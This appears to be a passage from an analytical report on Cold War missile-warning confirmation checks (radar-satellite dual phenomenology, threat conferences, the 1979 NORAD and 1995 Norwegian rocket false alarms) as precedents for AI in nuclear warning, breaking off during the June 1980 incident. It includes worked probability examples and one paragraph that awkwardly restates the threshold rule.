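# Cold War human confirmation checks as precedents for AI-enabled nuclear warning

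## Missile warning and its two kinds of error

A missile warning system is the set of sensors, computers, communication links and command posts through which a government learns that another state has fired missiles at it. The United States and the Soviet Union both built such systems during the Cold War, and both systems sometimes reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Several checks could keep these false alarms from leading to a launch. A second kind of sensor could confirm or contradict the first, and officers at separate command posts conferred about what they saw. In 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not believe his computer's report of an attack. US commanders now plan to use artificial intelligence in missile warning, and analysts who disagree about that plan cite the same Cold War checks as precedents. Some take them as proof that people must interpret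 the data, while others see them as a model for software that could catch false alarms itself.

Missile warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links through which leaders learn of an attack and can order or withhold nuclear use. The American system has some 250 parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the system's governing rule as "always/never", meaning that the forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order and that no weapon may ever launch or detonate without one.

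In a US Senate print from the 96th Congress (1979 to 1981), the warning part of this system has three segments: sensors that detect launches, computer centres and links that analyse and distribute the data, and command posts where officers interpret the data. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, judges whether an attack on North America is under way and warns both governments. Strategic Air Command, in Nebraska, controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles until 1992, when US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) took over its nuclear role. The National Military Command Center, in the Pentagon, connects the warning commands to the president and sends out launch orders. On the Soviet side, the Air Defence Forces ran the warning satellites and radars, and the Strategic Rocket Forces held the land-based missiles. The General Staff in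 Moscow connected both to the political leadership.

### From satellite to president

A large ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts. Satellites can detect the heat of the engines almost at once, while ground radars can't detect the missile until it climbs into view. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes what would happen on the American side after Russia fired a land-based missile. Blair was a former missile launch officer and a critic of rapid launch.

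| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile's exhaust and send the data to NORAD, STRATCOM, the Pentagon and other posts |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
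| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity with codes, and the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20 to 27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode on the United States |

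The warning teams thus have about three minutes for the first human judgement. A radio report carried by Ideastream Public Media (2017) gave the same figure, though it also drew on Blair. The order of the steps matters more than this figure. Officers call the president between minutes 4 and 9, based on satellite data and their confidence in it, but the radars report between minutes 10 and 15. On this schedule, a president hears of an attack before radar data can contradict the satellite data, and learns the radar result while already weighing a response.

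Estimates of the president's own share of the half hour vary a good deal, but none leaves time for much of an inquiry. Blair's schedule allows up to seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time officers need to establish that the attack is real and the time crews need to launch, and arrives at two or three minutes at best. *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment of ways to protect a new land-based missile, gives decision-makers less than fifteen minutes, but for a hypothetical future system.

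Missiles launched from submarines leave less time to respond. The Office of Technology Assessment put their flight time at 8 to 15 minutes to the central United States and 5 to 10 minutes to coastal targets such as Washington, if the submarines were close to shore. On Blair's schedule, a warhead could reach Washington before the president's briefing had finished. The 1981 study assumed that such missiles were too few and too inaccurate to be the main threat to the silos. Their likely targets were command posts and communication links, the people and equipment needed for any decision.

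### Launch under attack

The minutes matter so much because of an option called launch under attack, which means firing land-based missiles after the enemy has launched but before the enemy's warheads land. Writers define the phrase differently. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reserves it for a launch that follows the first nuclear explosions, and calls a launch before them "launch on tactical warning". This report always uses "launch under attack" to mean a launch before the enemy's warheads land.

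An accurate attack could destroy missiles in their fixed silos, but not missiles that had already launched. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, concluded that once American sensors could detect a Soviet launch, the United States would have time to fire its missiles before losing them. The first missile-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, which made a rudimentary form of launch on warning possible, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. By 1968 a Strategic Air Command history had described fire on warning as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. Later National Security Archive releases (2019) show that planners under Presidents Carter and Reagan wrote launch on warning and launch under attack into the national nuclear war plan.

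Waiting for warheads to land shows a government whether an alarm is real, because nothing explodes when it is false. A government that launches under attack acts before it has that evidence and cannot correct a mistake, since, as Lewis points out, nobody can countermand the launch order afterwards. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that no safeguard would remove the possibility of either error, launching when no attack is under way or failing to launch during a real one.

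Defenders of the option reply that a president need not use it. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, notes that a president can hold back and gather more information, though in some circumstances waiting could leave the country worse off. Proponents cited by the Council on Foreign Relations add that the United States has other nuclear forces that would survive a first strike, so no president has to fire the silo-based missiles in haste. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts also think a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. This last argument is strong, but it depends on false warning looking ambiguous. If an alarm arrives with high confidence, the president has a few minutes to decide and no obvious reason to doubt it. The safety of the option therefore depends on what the warning system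 does before anyone alerts the president.

### The threshold

The clearest public vocabulary for that earlier stage comes from an instruction that STRATCOM issued to its warning crews in 2011 and may since have replaced. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026; a different author from Hays) examines the released text, in which the instruction divides warning into three tasks. Detection is picking out an event, such as a missile launch, from satellites already in orbit and from background noise like aurora and solar glare. Discrimination is analysing the event's direction, location and other features to tell whether a launch threatens US interests. Notification is passing the result to the command centres by computer link or voice.

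Crews may mistake glare for a rocket, which is a failure of detection. They may classify a real rocket on a harmless path as a threat, which is a failure of discrimination. An operator may also release a message by accident, so the instruction requires two separate actions to send a regional missile report in peacetime.

For a single missile event, STRATCOM calls a report of something that did not occur a "false report" and an operator's failure to report a real event a "mission failure". For a whole attack, the corresponding errors are a false alarm, which is a report of an attack that is not happening, and a missed attack, which is a real attack that the system fails to report in time. An attack counts as missed even if a correct warning comes after the warheads arrive, because the warning is then useless. Some attacks may escape the sensors altogether. Blair thought that stealthy cruise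 missiles from submarines near the American coast would probably go undetected all the way to their targets.

When the sensors detect something, there is a tradeoff between the two errors. Suppose the system combines its evidence into a score, x, and reports an attack whenever x exceeds a threshold, t. The chance of a false alarm is the probability that x exceeds t when there is no attack. The chance of a missed attack is the probability that x is at or below t when there is one. Raising t makes false alarms less likely but missed attacks more likely.

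Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the scores of harmless events average 0 and those of real attacks average 3, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the system raises false alarms for 7 per cent of harmless events and misses 7 per cent of attacks. Raising the threshold to 2.5 cuts false alarms to 0.6 per cent but increases missed attacks to 31 per cent. Lowering it to 0.5 reverses these two rates. Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. If a new sensor raised the average score of real attacks to 5, a threshold of 2.5 would hold each error to 0.6 per cent.

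STRATCOM's own rules acknowledge this trade-off, describing the rate of mistaken reports as adjustable but impossible to reduce to zero. Crews set the rate differently for different jobs. In a regional war, short-range missiles arrive so quickly that commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. Strategic warning, which informs the president's nuclear decision, has to be "unambiguous". Hayes doubts that real information is ever that clear, and suggests that procedures that assume it is may mislead the people who use them.

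Where the threshold ought to sit depends on what each error would cost and on the prior probability, meaning how likely an attack seemed before the alarm came in. If p is the prior probability, the rule that minimises expected cost is to report an attack when

A missile warning system can make two kinds of error: it can report an attack that isn't happening, or miss one that is. To minimize expected harm, it should report an attack when the sensor data x satisfy P(x | attack) / P(x | no attack) > (harm of a false alarm / harm of a missed attack) × (1 − p) / p, where p is the probability of an attack before the data are considered. The left side measures how much more likely the data are if there is an attack than if there isn't. The evidence required increases with the harm of a false alarm, and decreases with the harm of a missed attack and the prior probability of an attack.

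The left side measures how much better the evidence fits an attack than a harmless event. In quiet times p is tiny, so the right side is large and only very strong evidence should pass. In a crisis p rises, so weaker evidence is enough. STRATCOM's procedures for regional warning are similarly looser in a crisis or war, when a site commander may drop the second of the two actions needed to release a report. As a result, crews are quickest to pass on an alarm when leaders are most ready to believe it.

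A confirmation check that only demands more before anyone sounds the alarm will reduce false alarms but increase missed attacks, just as a higher threshold would. If the check brings in new evidence, it can reduce both errors, but gathering that evidence takes time, which is scarce under a policy of launch under attack.

### Software that advises

Machine learning produces software whose rules come from examples. An engineer writing a conventional launch detector might specify that any infrared source above a set brightness for a set number of seconds counts as a missile. With machine learning, the engineer instead supplies many recordings labelled "launch" or "not a launch", and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting detector may pick up patterns that no engineer would have thought to specify, but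 it still needs a threshold. Training it for missile warning is difficult because no large nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so developers must rely on test launches and simulations.

Decision support is software that informs or advises a person who keeps the formal power to decide. It long predates machine learning and need not use it. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, treat decision support as the stage after warning. Once sensors have detected a possible threat, decision-support systems combine sensor data, intelligence and communications into one picture that commanders can use to compare courses of action. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner expect AI to be used mainly in warning and decision support, and to reduce false positives and speed up confirmation. They infer this from official statements and outside research, which is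 weaker evidence than a description of a working system.

A program that rates an alarm as 95 per cent likely to be real gives advice on warning but does not control launch. US officials have set their firmest limits on AI's role in launch. Hays quotes a policy statement in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which says AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. He also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, who promised in 2025 to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. The promise about informing is harder to interpret, because an officer may formally approve every assessment with no evidence except the program's output. A president with a few minutes to decide is even further from the raw data.

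The Cold War cases are the only record of people checking nuclear alarms under real pressure. A case is a precedent for a new system only if the new system shares whatever produced the earlier result, and not just missiles, sensors and a deadline. If a false alarm was dismissed because radar did not detect the missiles a satellite had reported, the case supports a new system only if that system also has an independent source that can contradict the alarm. If the alarm was dismissed because officers at different posts had time to compare information, the new system must still give them enough time and different information to compare. The errors must also be similar, since a check that caught a faulty component may not help when a trained program misjudges an unfamiliar event with high confidence.

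Neither superpower ever faced a real nuclear missile attack, so every alarm these checks stopped was false. An officer who rejected every alarm would have had a perfect record. The history can therefore show how a check stopped false alarms, but not how many real attacks it would have missed, however closely the Cold War systems resemble AI-enabled ones. For each check, the remaining questions are what stopped the false alarms and whether that would still be present once software had merged the sensor streams into a single assessment.

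## Dual phenomenology, or confirmation by two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology means confirming a missile attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radar. The satellite detects the hot plume from the missile's engines in the first minutes of flight. Several minutes later, the radar detects radio echoes from the missile or the warheads it has released. These echoes don't depend on heat, so radar can track an object long after its engines have burned out. Bright cloud may look like a plume to a satellite, but it won't return an echo along a missile's path.

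The satellites filter out many false signals before any radar is involved. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this filtering on the American Defense Support Program satellites, which first flew in 1970. Each satellite sweeps a line of about 6,000 infrared detectors across the Earth every ten seconds, and each detector records the light from a square roughly a kilometre wide. Software removes the slowly varying background and keeps any signal above a set threshold. It then compares that signal with readings from ten seconds earlier and later. A missile usually moves into another square between readings, while most natural signals hardly move.

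The detectors also work at wavelengths that the lower atmosphere absorbs, which dims sunlight reflected from low cloud. This absorption also delays detection by about a minute, because it hides a missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres. All these filters still depend on infrared light. Radar is useful as a second sensor because a reflection that gets past all the filters does not affect it.

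*HQ Space Delta 4* (2022), a Space Operations Command directive for the unit that runs the American warning sensors, describes the satellites and radars as "separate and distinct" systems, neither of which can provide unambiguous strategic warning by itself. The radars are supposed to confirm independently whether a launch detected by satellite is an inbound threat, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's (2016) evaluation of radar sites in the United States, Greenland and Britain, which the Pentagon released in part in 2018. On Blair's schedule, however, the first call to the president goes out before the radars report, and so before the warning can be unambiguous by the military's own standard.

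Dual phenomenology differs from stereo coverage, in which two infrared satellites view the same plume from different angles. Stereo coverage lets officers locate a missile in three dimensions, and it protects against some kinds of glare, since sunlight that reflects straight into one satellite will probably miss the other. Arms Control Wonk (2008) examined satellite images of rocket launches and found that clouds near the edge of the Earth became much brighter when the sun, the Earth and the satellite almost lined up. The Soviet Union began keeping a satellite at a second viewing angle the year after its 1983 false alarm, which Forden and colleagues attribute to such a reflection. But both satellites detect heat, so a harmless source that really is hot can set off both. A spare copy of one sensor gives even less protection. It helps if the first sensor breaks down, but if it has the same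 view and runs the same software, it will repeat the first one's mistakes.

STRATCOM's 2011 instruction to its warning crews, SI 534-16, sets separate ratings for stereo coverage and dual phenomenology. For attacks on North America, managers rate the infrared satellites and the radars by how much of the threat area each system covers: red for less than 25 per cent, yellow for 25 to 74.9 per cent, and green for 75 per cent or more. A further rating, "warning coverage", uses both to show how well the system can provide dual phenomenology for missiles launched from land or submarines. For regional warning, the rating depends on stereo coverage, and an area is green only if two satellites can view all of it. Hayes, whose institute obtained the instruction through a freedom of information request, notes that STRATCOM may have since replaced it.

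All of these ratings measure the area covered. A green rating for both satellites and radars means two kinds of sensor cover most of the places an attack could come from. It doesn't show how often the two would be wrong at the same time, and most of the value of a second alarm depends on that.

### How much a second alarm adds

Two sensors are conditionally independent if, given whether an attack is under way, an error by one does not change the probability of an error by the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of an attack before any alarm are 1 to 1,000,000, and that each sensor detects a real attack with probability 0.99 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.001.

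An alarm is then 0.99 / 0.001 = 990 times more likely during an attack than without one. To update the odds, multiply them by this ratio:

Odds after one alarm = (1 / 1,000,000) × 990 ≈ 0.00099

This is a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Although the sensor is right 99.9 per cent of the time when nothing is happening, its alarm is almost certainly false, because attacks are so much rarer than errors. If a second sensor also gives an alarm, and the two are conditionally independent, the same ratio applies again:

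Odds after two alarms = (1 / 1,000,000) × 990 × 990 ≈ 0.98

The second alarm raises the probability of an attack nearly 500-fold, to about 49.5 per cent. It is no higher because two independent sensors give a false alarm together once in a million cases, which is about as rare as the attack itself.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a shared cause that sets off both sensors. This cause occurs with probability 0.0001. The sensors can also give unrelated false alarms at the same time, with probability 0.0009 × 0.0009, but that adds less than one in a million. The total probability of a double false alarm is about 0.0001008, roughly a hundred times what it was before. A real attack still sets off both sensors with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so:

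Odds after two alarms with a shared cause = (1 / 1,000,000) × (0.9801 / 0.0001008) ≈ 0.0097

The probability falls from 49.5 per cent to about 1 per cent, even though each sensor is as accurate as before and nine-tenths of its false alarms are still unrelated to the other's. The second alarm now multiplies the odds by about 10 instead of 990. More sensors wouldn't help if the same cause set off all of them, because the probability of all the sensors giving a false alarm together could never fall below 0.0001.

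The result also depends heavily on the prior probability. The table repeats the calculation for a crisis in which the odds of an attack are already 1 to 1,000. Its last two rows cover a satellite alarm that the radar doesn't confirm.

| Evidence | Probability of attack if prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000 | Probability of attack if prior odds are 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | 49.5% | 99.9% |
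| Two alarms, with a tenth of false alarms sharing a cause | 1% | 91% |
| Satellite alarm, no radar detection, missiles should be in view | 0.001% | 1% |
| Satellite alarm, no radar detection, missiles not yet in view | 0.1% | 50% |

In a crisis, one alarm makes an attack as probable as two independent alarms do in quiet times. A shared cause of false alarms also becomes harder to notice. When the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000,000, a shared cause makes a pair of alarms nearly worthless. At 1 to 1,000, the same pair implies a 91 per cent chance of attack, which leaders might well treat as certainty even though one such pair in eleven would be false.

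Shared causes can arise anywhere the two streams of data meet. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer at Cheyenne Mountain, the American warning centre in Colorado, and the tape imitated all the signals of a massive Soviet attack. The satellites and radars were working properly, and the fault lay between them and the people reading the displays. Forden and colleagues recount that officials found the mistake by checking the raw satellite data. Software that merges the streams could also introduce a shared cause, and the Jamestown Foundation thinks China's interest in such software may undermine dual phenomenology there.

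A rule that both sensors must agree also makes missed attacks more likely. If each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, both detect only about 98 per cent, so the rule roughly doubles the share of attacks that go unreported. Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, describe this problem in the satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Ground software that waits for several sensors to agree is less likely to issue a report, which insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome". The usual remedy is to buy more sensors. Missile warning avoids some of this problem because officers can pass on a satellite alarm before radar confirms it.

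### When the radar detects nothing

If a satellite reports a launch but the radar finds no missiles, the alarm is probably false. With the same numbers, the probability that the radar detects nothing is 0.01 during an attack and 0.999 when there is no attack. A blank radar screen is therefore about 100 times more likely without an attack, and it cuts the odds of an attack by that factor. Even in the crisis example, it lowers the probability of an attack from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent.

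This reasoning holds only if the missiles should already be in the radar's view. Radio waves from a warning radar travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything below the horizon. Five minutes after a launch from central Russia, an American radar would probably detect nothing whether the launch was real or not. The ratio is then 1, so the blank screen does not change the odds given by the satellite alarm. An officer who found it reassuring at that point would risk missing a real attack.

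Gaps in coverage cause the same problem for longer. A radar system can be rated green under SI 534-16 with up to a quarter of the threat area uncovered. If an attack were equally likely from anywhere in the threat area, a blank screen across the whole system would then cut the odds of an attack only about fourfold, instead of a hundredfold. Officers can learn more from a blank screen when a satellite has shown them the launch site, because they can work out whether and when the missile should cross a radar's view.

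Russia's gaps were much worse after the Soviet Union broke up. Forden and colleagues reported in 2000 that Russia had lost an important radar station in Latvia and had no radar covering one approach from the Pacific. American submarine-launched Trident missiles could have reached Moscow by that route without warning. If Russia's radars had detected nothing, that would have been no evidence against an attack from the Pacific.

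An attacker could also blind a radar. Postol (2022) shows how X-rays from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would strip electrons from the air 60 to 80 kilometres up. That layer would absorb radar signals, so missiles behind it could pass undetected. A radar crew would need to know that their signals were still getting through before taking a blank screen to mean that no missiles were coming. The United States has satellite sensors that should detect the explosion itself, which would at least warn the crew not to trust the screen.

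### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

The best-known test of Russia's warning system after the Cold War involved a real rocket. On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia thought its altitude and range closely matched those of a Trident II missile. Norway had announced the launch about a month earlier. The Oslo Nuclear Project, which has studied the incident in Norwegian archives, confirms that Norwegian authorities had notified Russia, but the notice hadn't reached the crew on duty.

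Forden and colleagues explain why the rocket looked like a Trident on radar. Its first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third stage burned out below the horizon, then coasted up into view behind the rocket, at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage climbed much as a Trident's second stage would, and the nosecone came off at a similar height and speed.

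The rocket was cause for alarm even though it was alone and flying away from Russia. It crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow, so it could have been carrying warheads meant to explode high up and blind the radars before a larger attack. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, took part in assessing the alert.

Forden and colleagues think the satellites did much to resolve the alarm. Russia had enough of them in orbit to watch the American missile fields continuously, and they had detected no launches there. A blinding attack made little sense if no missiles were following it. The satellites couldn't rule out an attack by other Tridents, because they didn't cover the parts of the Atlantic and Pacific from which submarines could fire. This gap may be why Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Russia has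 never released an official account, so this explanation rests on physics and later reports.

The second sensor helped, but it didn't contradict the first. The satellites covered the American missile fields and gave good evidence that no attack was coming from there, but they gave no evidence about the object off Norway. If a satellite had covered the Norwegian Sea, it would have detected the rocket's hot plume. The two sensors would then have agreed, correctly, that there was a rocket, and the alert would have been more frightening.

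The case shows that sensors with different physics do not always have independent errors. If sunlight causes a satellite to detect a false plume, radar is unlikely to show a matching false echo. But a harmless rocket produces a real plume and a real echo, so two good sensors will nearly always both detect it. For this kind of error, the shared-cause figure of a tenth is far too low.

Harmless launches are also common. Hayes cites a figure of 6 to 20 missiles detected in an uneventful shift at the Colorado base that runs the American warning satellites. Agreement between the sensors can't rule these launches out, so officers must dismiss them by looking at where the missile is going and what else is happening.

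Western analysts have treated the alert as a possible failure of Russian command and control, while Russian experts have replied that it proved the system works under serious threat. The record partly supports both views, since the system misclassified the rocket but Russia's leaders still reached the right decision. However, they had ten minutes to track one object during a fairly calm period. In a crisis, they might not have had that much time or been as willing to assume the rocket was harmless.

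### Hypersonic weapons and new satellites

How much radar contributes depends on how high a weapon flies. A traditional warhead arcs far into space, so it comes over the radar's horizon while still far away. A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from its booster rocket and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, changing course as it goes.

For a radar at ground level, an object 1,000 kilometres up comes over the horizon when it is about 3,700 kilometres away, but an object 50 kilometres up does so only at about 800 kilometres. If both flew straight at the radar at 6 kilometres per second, the first would be in view for about ten minutes before arriving and the second for just over two. These heights and speeds are round numbers, not data about a particular weapon, and a radar placed well forward of the target would give more time. Even so, a leader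 who waited for radar confirmation of a low-flying weapon might have no time left to decide.

Current American infrared warning satellites also can't easily detect, identify or track the hypersonic weapons that rival states are developing, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In response, the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $35 billion through the 2029 fiscal year on a constellation of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit. Some relay data, and others carry infrared sensors that should detect a missile's launch and then follow the heat that a hypersonic vehicle gives off as it pushes through the air. The Pentagon also plans 24 to 36 warning satellites in medium orbit.

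These satellites could strengthen warning because more of them will view each launch, and from different angles, so glare that affects one should rarely affect the rest. Losing a few will also matter less than losing one of today's few high-orbit satellites. A satellite that tracks a hot vehicle through the air also provides some evidence that a plume alone can't, because a reflection from a cloud won't keep moving towards a target.

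They are still all infrared sensors, and many may share designs, software and methods for filtering out the background. GAO notes that separating a target from background clutter is harder in low orbit because the satellite moves so fast relative to the ground. If one processing error caused many satellites to misread the same clutter, their agreement would look like overwhelming confirmation but add little evidence beyond the first alarm.

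The new constellation therefore improves stereo coverage more than it improves dual phenomenology. This is a clear gain for traditional missiles, since the radars will still provide a different kind of evidence. For low-flying weapons, leaders would face a difficult choice between relying on many infrared reports that may share a cause and waiting for a radar report that may come too late.

### An object and an intention

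Several analysts conclude that dual phenomenology confirms an object but not the intention behind it. Two sensors can establish that something has launched, where it came from and roughly where it is going, but not that a government ordered an attack or that the weapon is nuclear. Nuño and Standley write in War on the Rocks that a tracked missile might carry a conventional warhead, and that only an explosion would show whether it was nuclear. They would pair infrared sensors with detectors for nuclear explosions, which also work on different physical principles. That combination can prove that an attack is nuclear, but too late for a launch under attack.

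Agreement between sensors can also make an alarm harder to question. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, cites the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the warning system leaves leaders "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". By the time satellites and radars agree, a president has only minutes and no independent way to test their data. Garwin's complaint is fair for a president but less so for the warning system as a whole. As Sankaran explains, NORAD officers weigh the sensor data against intelligence about the political and military situation before passing on their assessment, and they can consider evidence about intention at that stage.

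Official documents don't answer the objection directly, but SI 534-16 partly answers it with a discrimination step, in which crews judge whether a launch is a threat. The instruction also has categories for sorting planned launches by the United States and cooperating countries in advance, including one for research rockets that the sensors might pick up by chance. An American crew can dismiss a rocket like the Black Brant because they expect it, even when every sensor confirms it. This works only if the launching country gives notice and the notice reaches the people on duty. In 1995 Norway gave notice a month ahead, but the crew at Olenegorsk didn't know about the launch.

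## Threat assessment conferences, or confirmation by people at separate posts

During the Cold War, duty officers at four American command posts discussed possible attacks by telephone. The posts were NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. These calls were a better check on a warning when each post had its own evidence than when it only repeated what another post had sent.

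After investigating two false alarms from June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater described the data lines between the posts in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which scanned for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts. NORAD also analysed this data and sent its results to the other three. A duty officer at SAC or the Pentagon therefore had two displays of a submarine attack, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers. All other sensors, including the northern radars that would track land-based missiles, sent data only to NORAD, so the other posts had to rely on its analysis.

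### The three levels

A missile display conference was the routine first-level call to assess a detected launch. According to *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer's article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon centre opened the call while NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world. The director then told the other posts whether the launch threatened North America. Operators at the Pave Paws sites reported their confidence in a detection along with the data. Seventy-eight of these calls in 1979 concerned a possible threat to North America, and far more concerned harmless events.

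If a threat seemed possible, officers moved to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They judged the threat and ordered first steps to protect the forces. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but none had taken place when Hart and Goldwater reported.

| Level | Who convened it | Who joined | What they had to go on | What could follow |
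|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | Pentagon duty officer | Duty officers at the command posts | Direct sensor lines, NORAD's analysis and reports from sensor crews | Bomber crews start their engines |
| Threat assessment conference | Pentagon duty officer, usually on NORAD's judgement that a threat was possible | Senior officers and White House duty staff | The same data, but only by voice for people away from the posts | Airborne command posts prepare to fly or take off |
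| Missile attack conference | Pentagon centre | The president and senior advisers | The posts' assessments, by voice | The president could order a nuclear response |

In practice precautions could run ahead of the calls. SAC could start its bombers' engines before any conference had begun.

According to a February 1977 White House table published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference was to become a missile attack conference, the top level, immediately if NORAD assessed the threat as medium or high. The national security adviser or a deputy would join, and the president would join when the senior person on the call asked.

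Conferences at higher levels added more senior people, but not necessarily more evidence. President Carter once took part in a simulated missile attack exercise, and his deputy national security adviser later recalled that over 20 people were on the line, according to the National Security Archive. Carter did not know who most of them were. A president in that position could hear the posts' conclusions but had little chance of telling which speakers had seen sensor data themselves.

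### Mount Hebo, October 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon centre phoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. In a memo written that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) recalled hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

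Odom believed that the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call with Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom could have put the president on the line at once, but the data would have been too uncertain for a decision.

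NORAD's stated confidence was a poor guide here. A few weeks earlier, a high-confidence track from the PARCS radar in North Dakota had turned out to be a space object falling out of orbit. A radar crew can be right that their equipment is working and that an object is there, but wrong about what it is. Asking the crew again would probably not have corrected that kind of mistake, and Odom's memo does not mention anyone doing so.

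The duty officer rejected the Mount Hebo alarm without knowing its cause. Two days later, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a falling Soviet space object looked less and less likely to be the cause. The radar's software should have distinguished such objects from missiles. Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of low orbit.

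Officers could also judge an alarm by which sensor raised it. In June 1978 a computer error at PARCS set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that PARCS was one of the last systems in the warning sequence, so a real attack was very unlikely from the start. The conferees needed to know the order in which sensors should report, as well as what each one showed.

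### A simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the false data looked much more like a war. NORAD was testing new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual story, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. After a four-month inquiry, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force's chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

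*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes the best account of how officers found the error, which is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began their alert and verification procedures. NORAD's system had also automatically sent the warning to other command centres, as designed. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions, because they received some data directly from the sensors.

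NORAD's staff also found contradictions in about a minute. Their display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the warning satellites had detected no launches, though both were working normally. The Pentagon's duty officer had convened a threat assessment conference, which rejected the alarm less than six minutes after it began.

The officers therefore did check the central computer's display, mainly against data from the sensors. They also seem to have contacted the sensor sites. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that communication between the warning centre and the radar sites indicated that the radars were not detecting an attack.

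Accounts differ on how long this took, partly because suspecting an error is quicker than agreeing to end an alert. Air & Space Forces Magazine says NORAD officials took three minutes to realise and correct the mistake. NORAD briefers told Senator Hart that they had thought a false warning very probable almost from the start. Brown's six minutes is the safest figure for the whole process because he reported it to the president within two weeks of the event.

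Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, tells a more alarming version that he heard from Brzezinski. In it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski intended to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to the November alarm. Three calls are hard to fit into six minutes, and Gates was repeating Brzezinski's recollection, so the details may be wrong. But the story shows how an alarm could travel towards the president while officers were still checking it.

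### A failed chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC officers phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. The SAC display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference.

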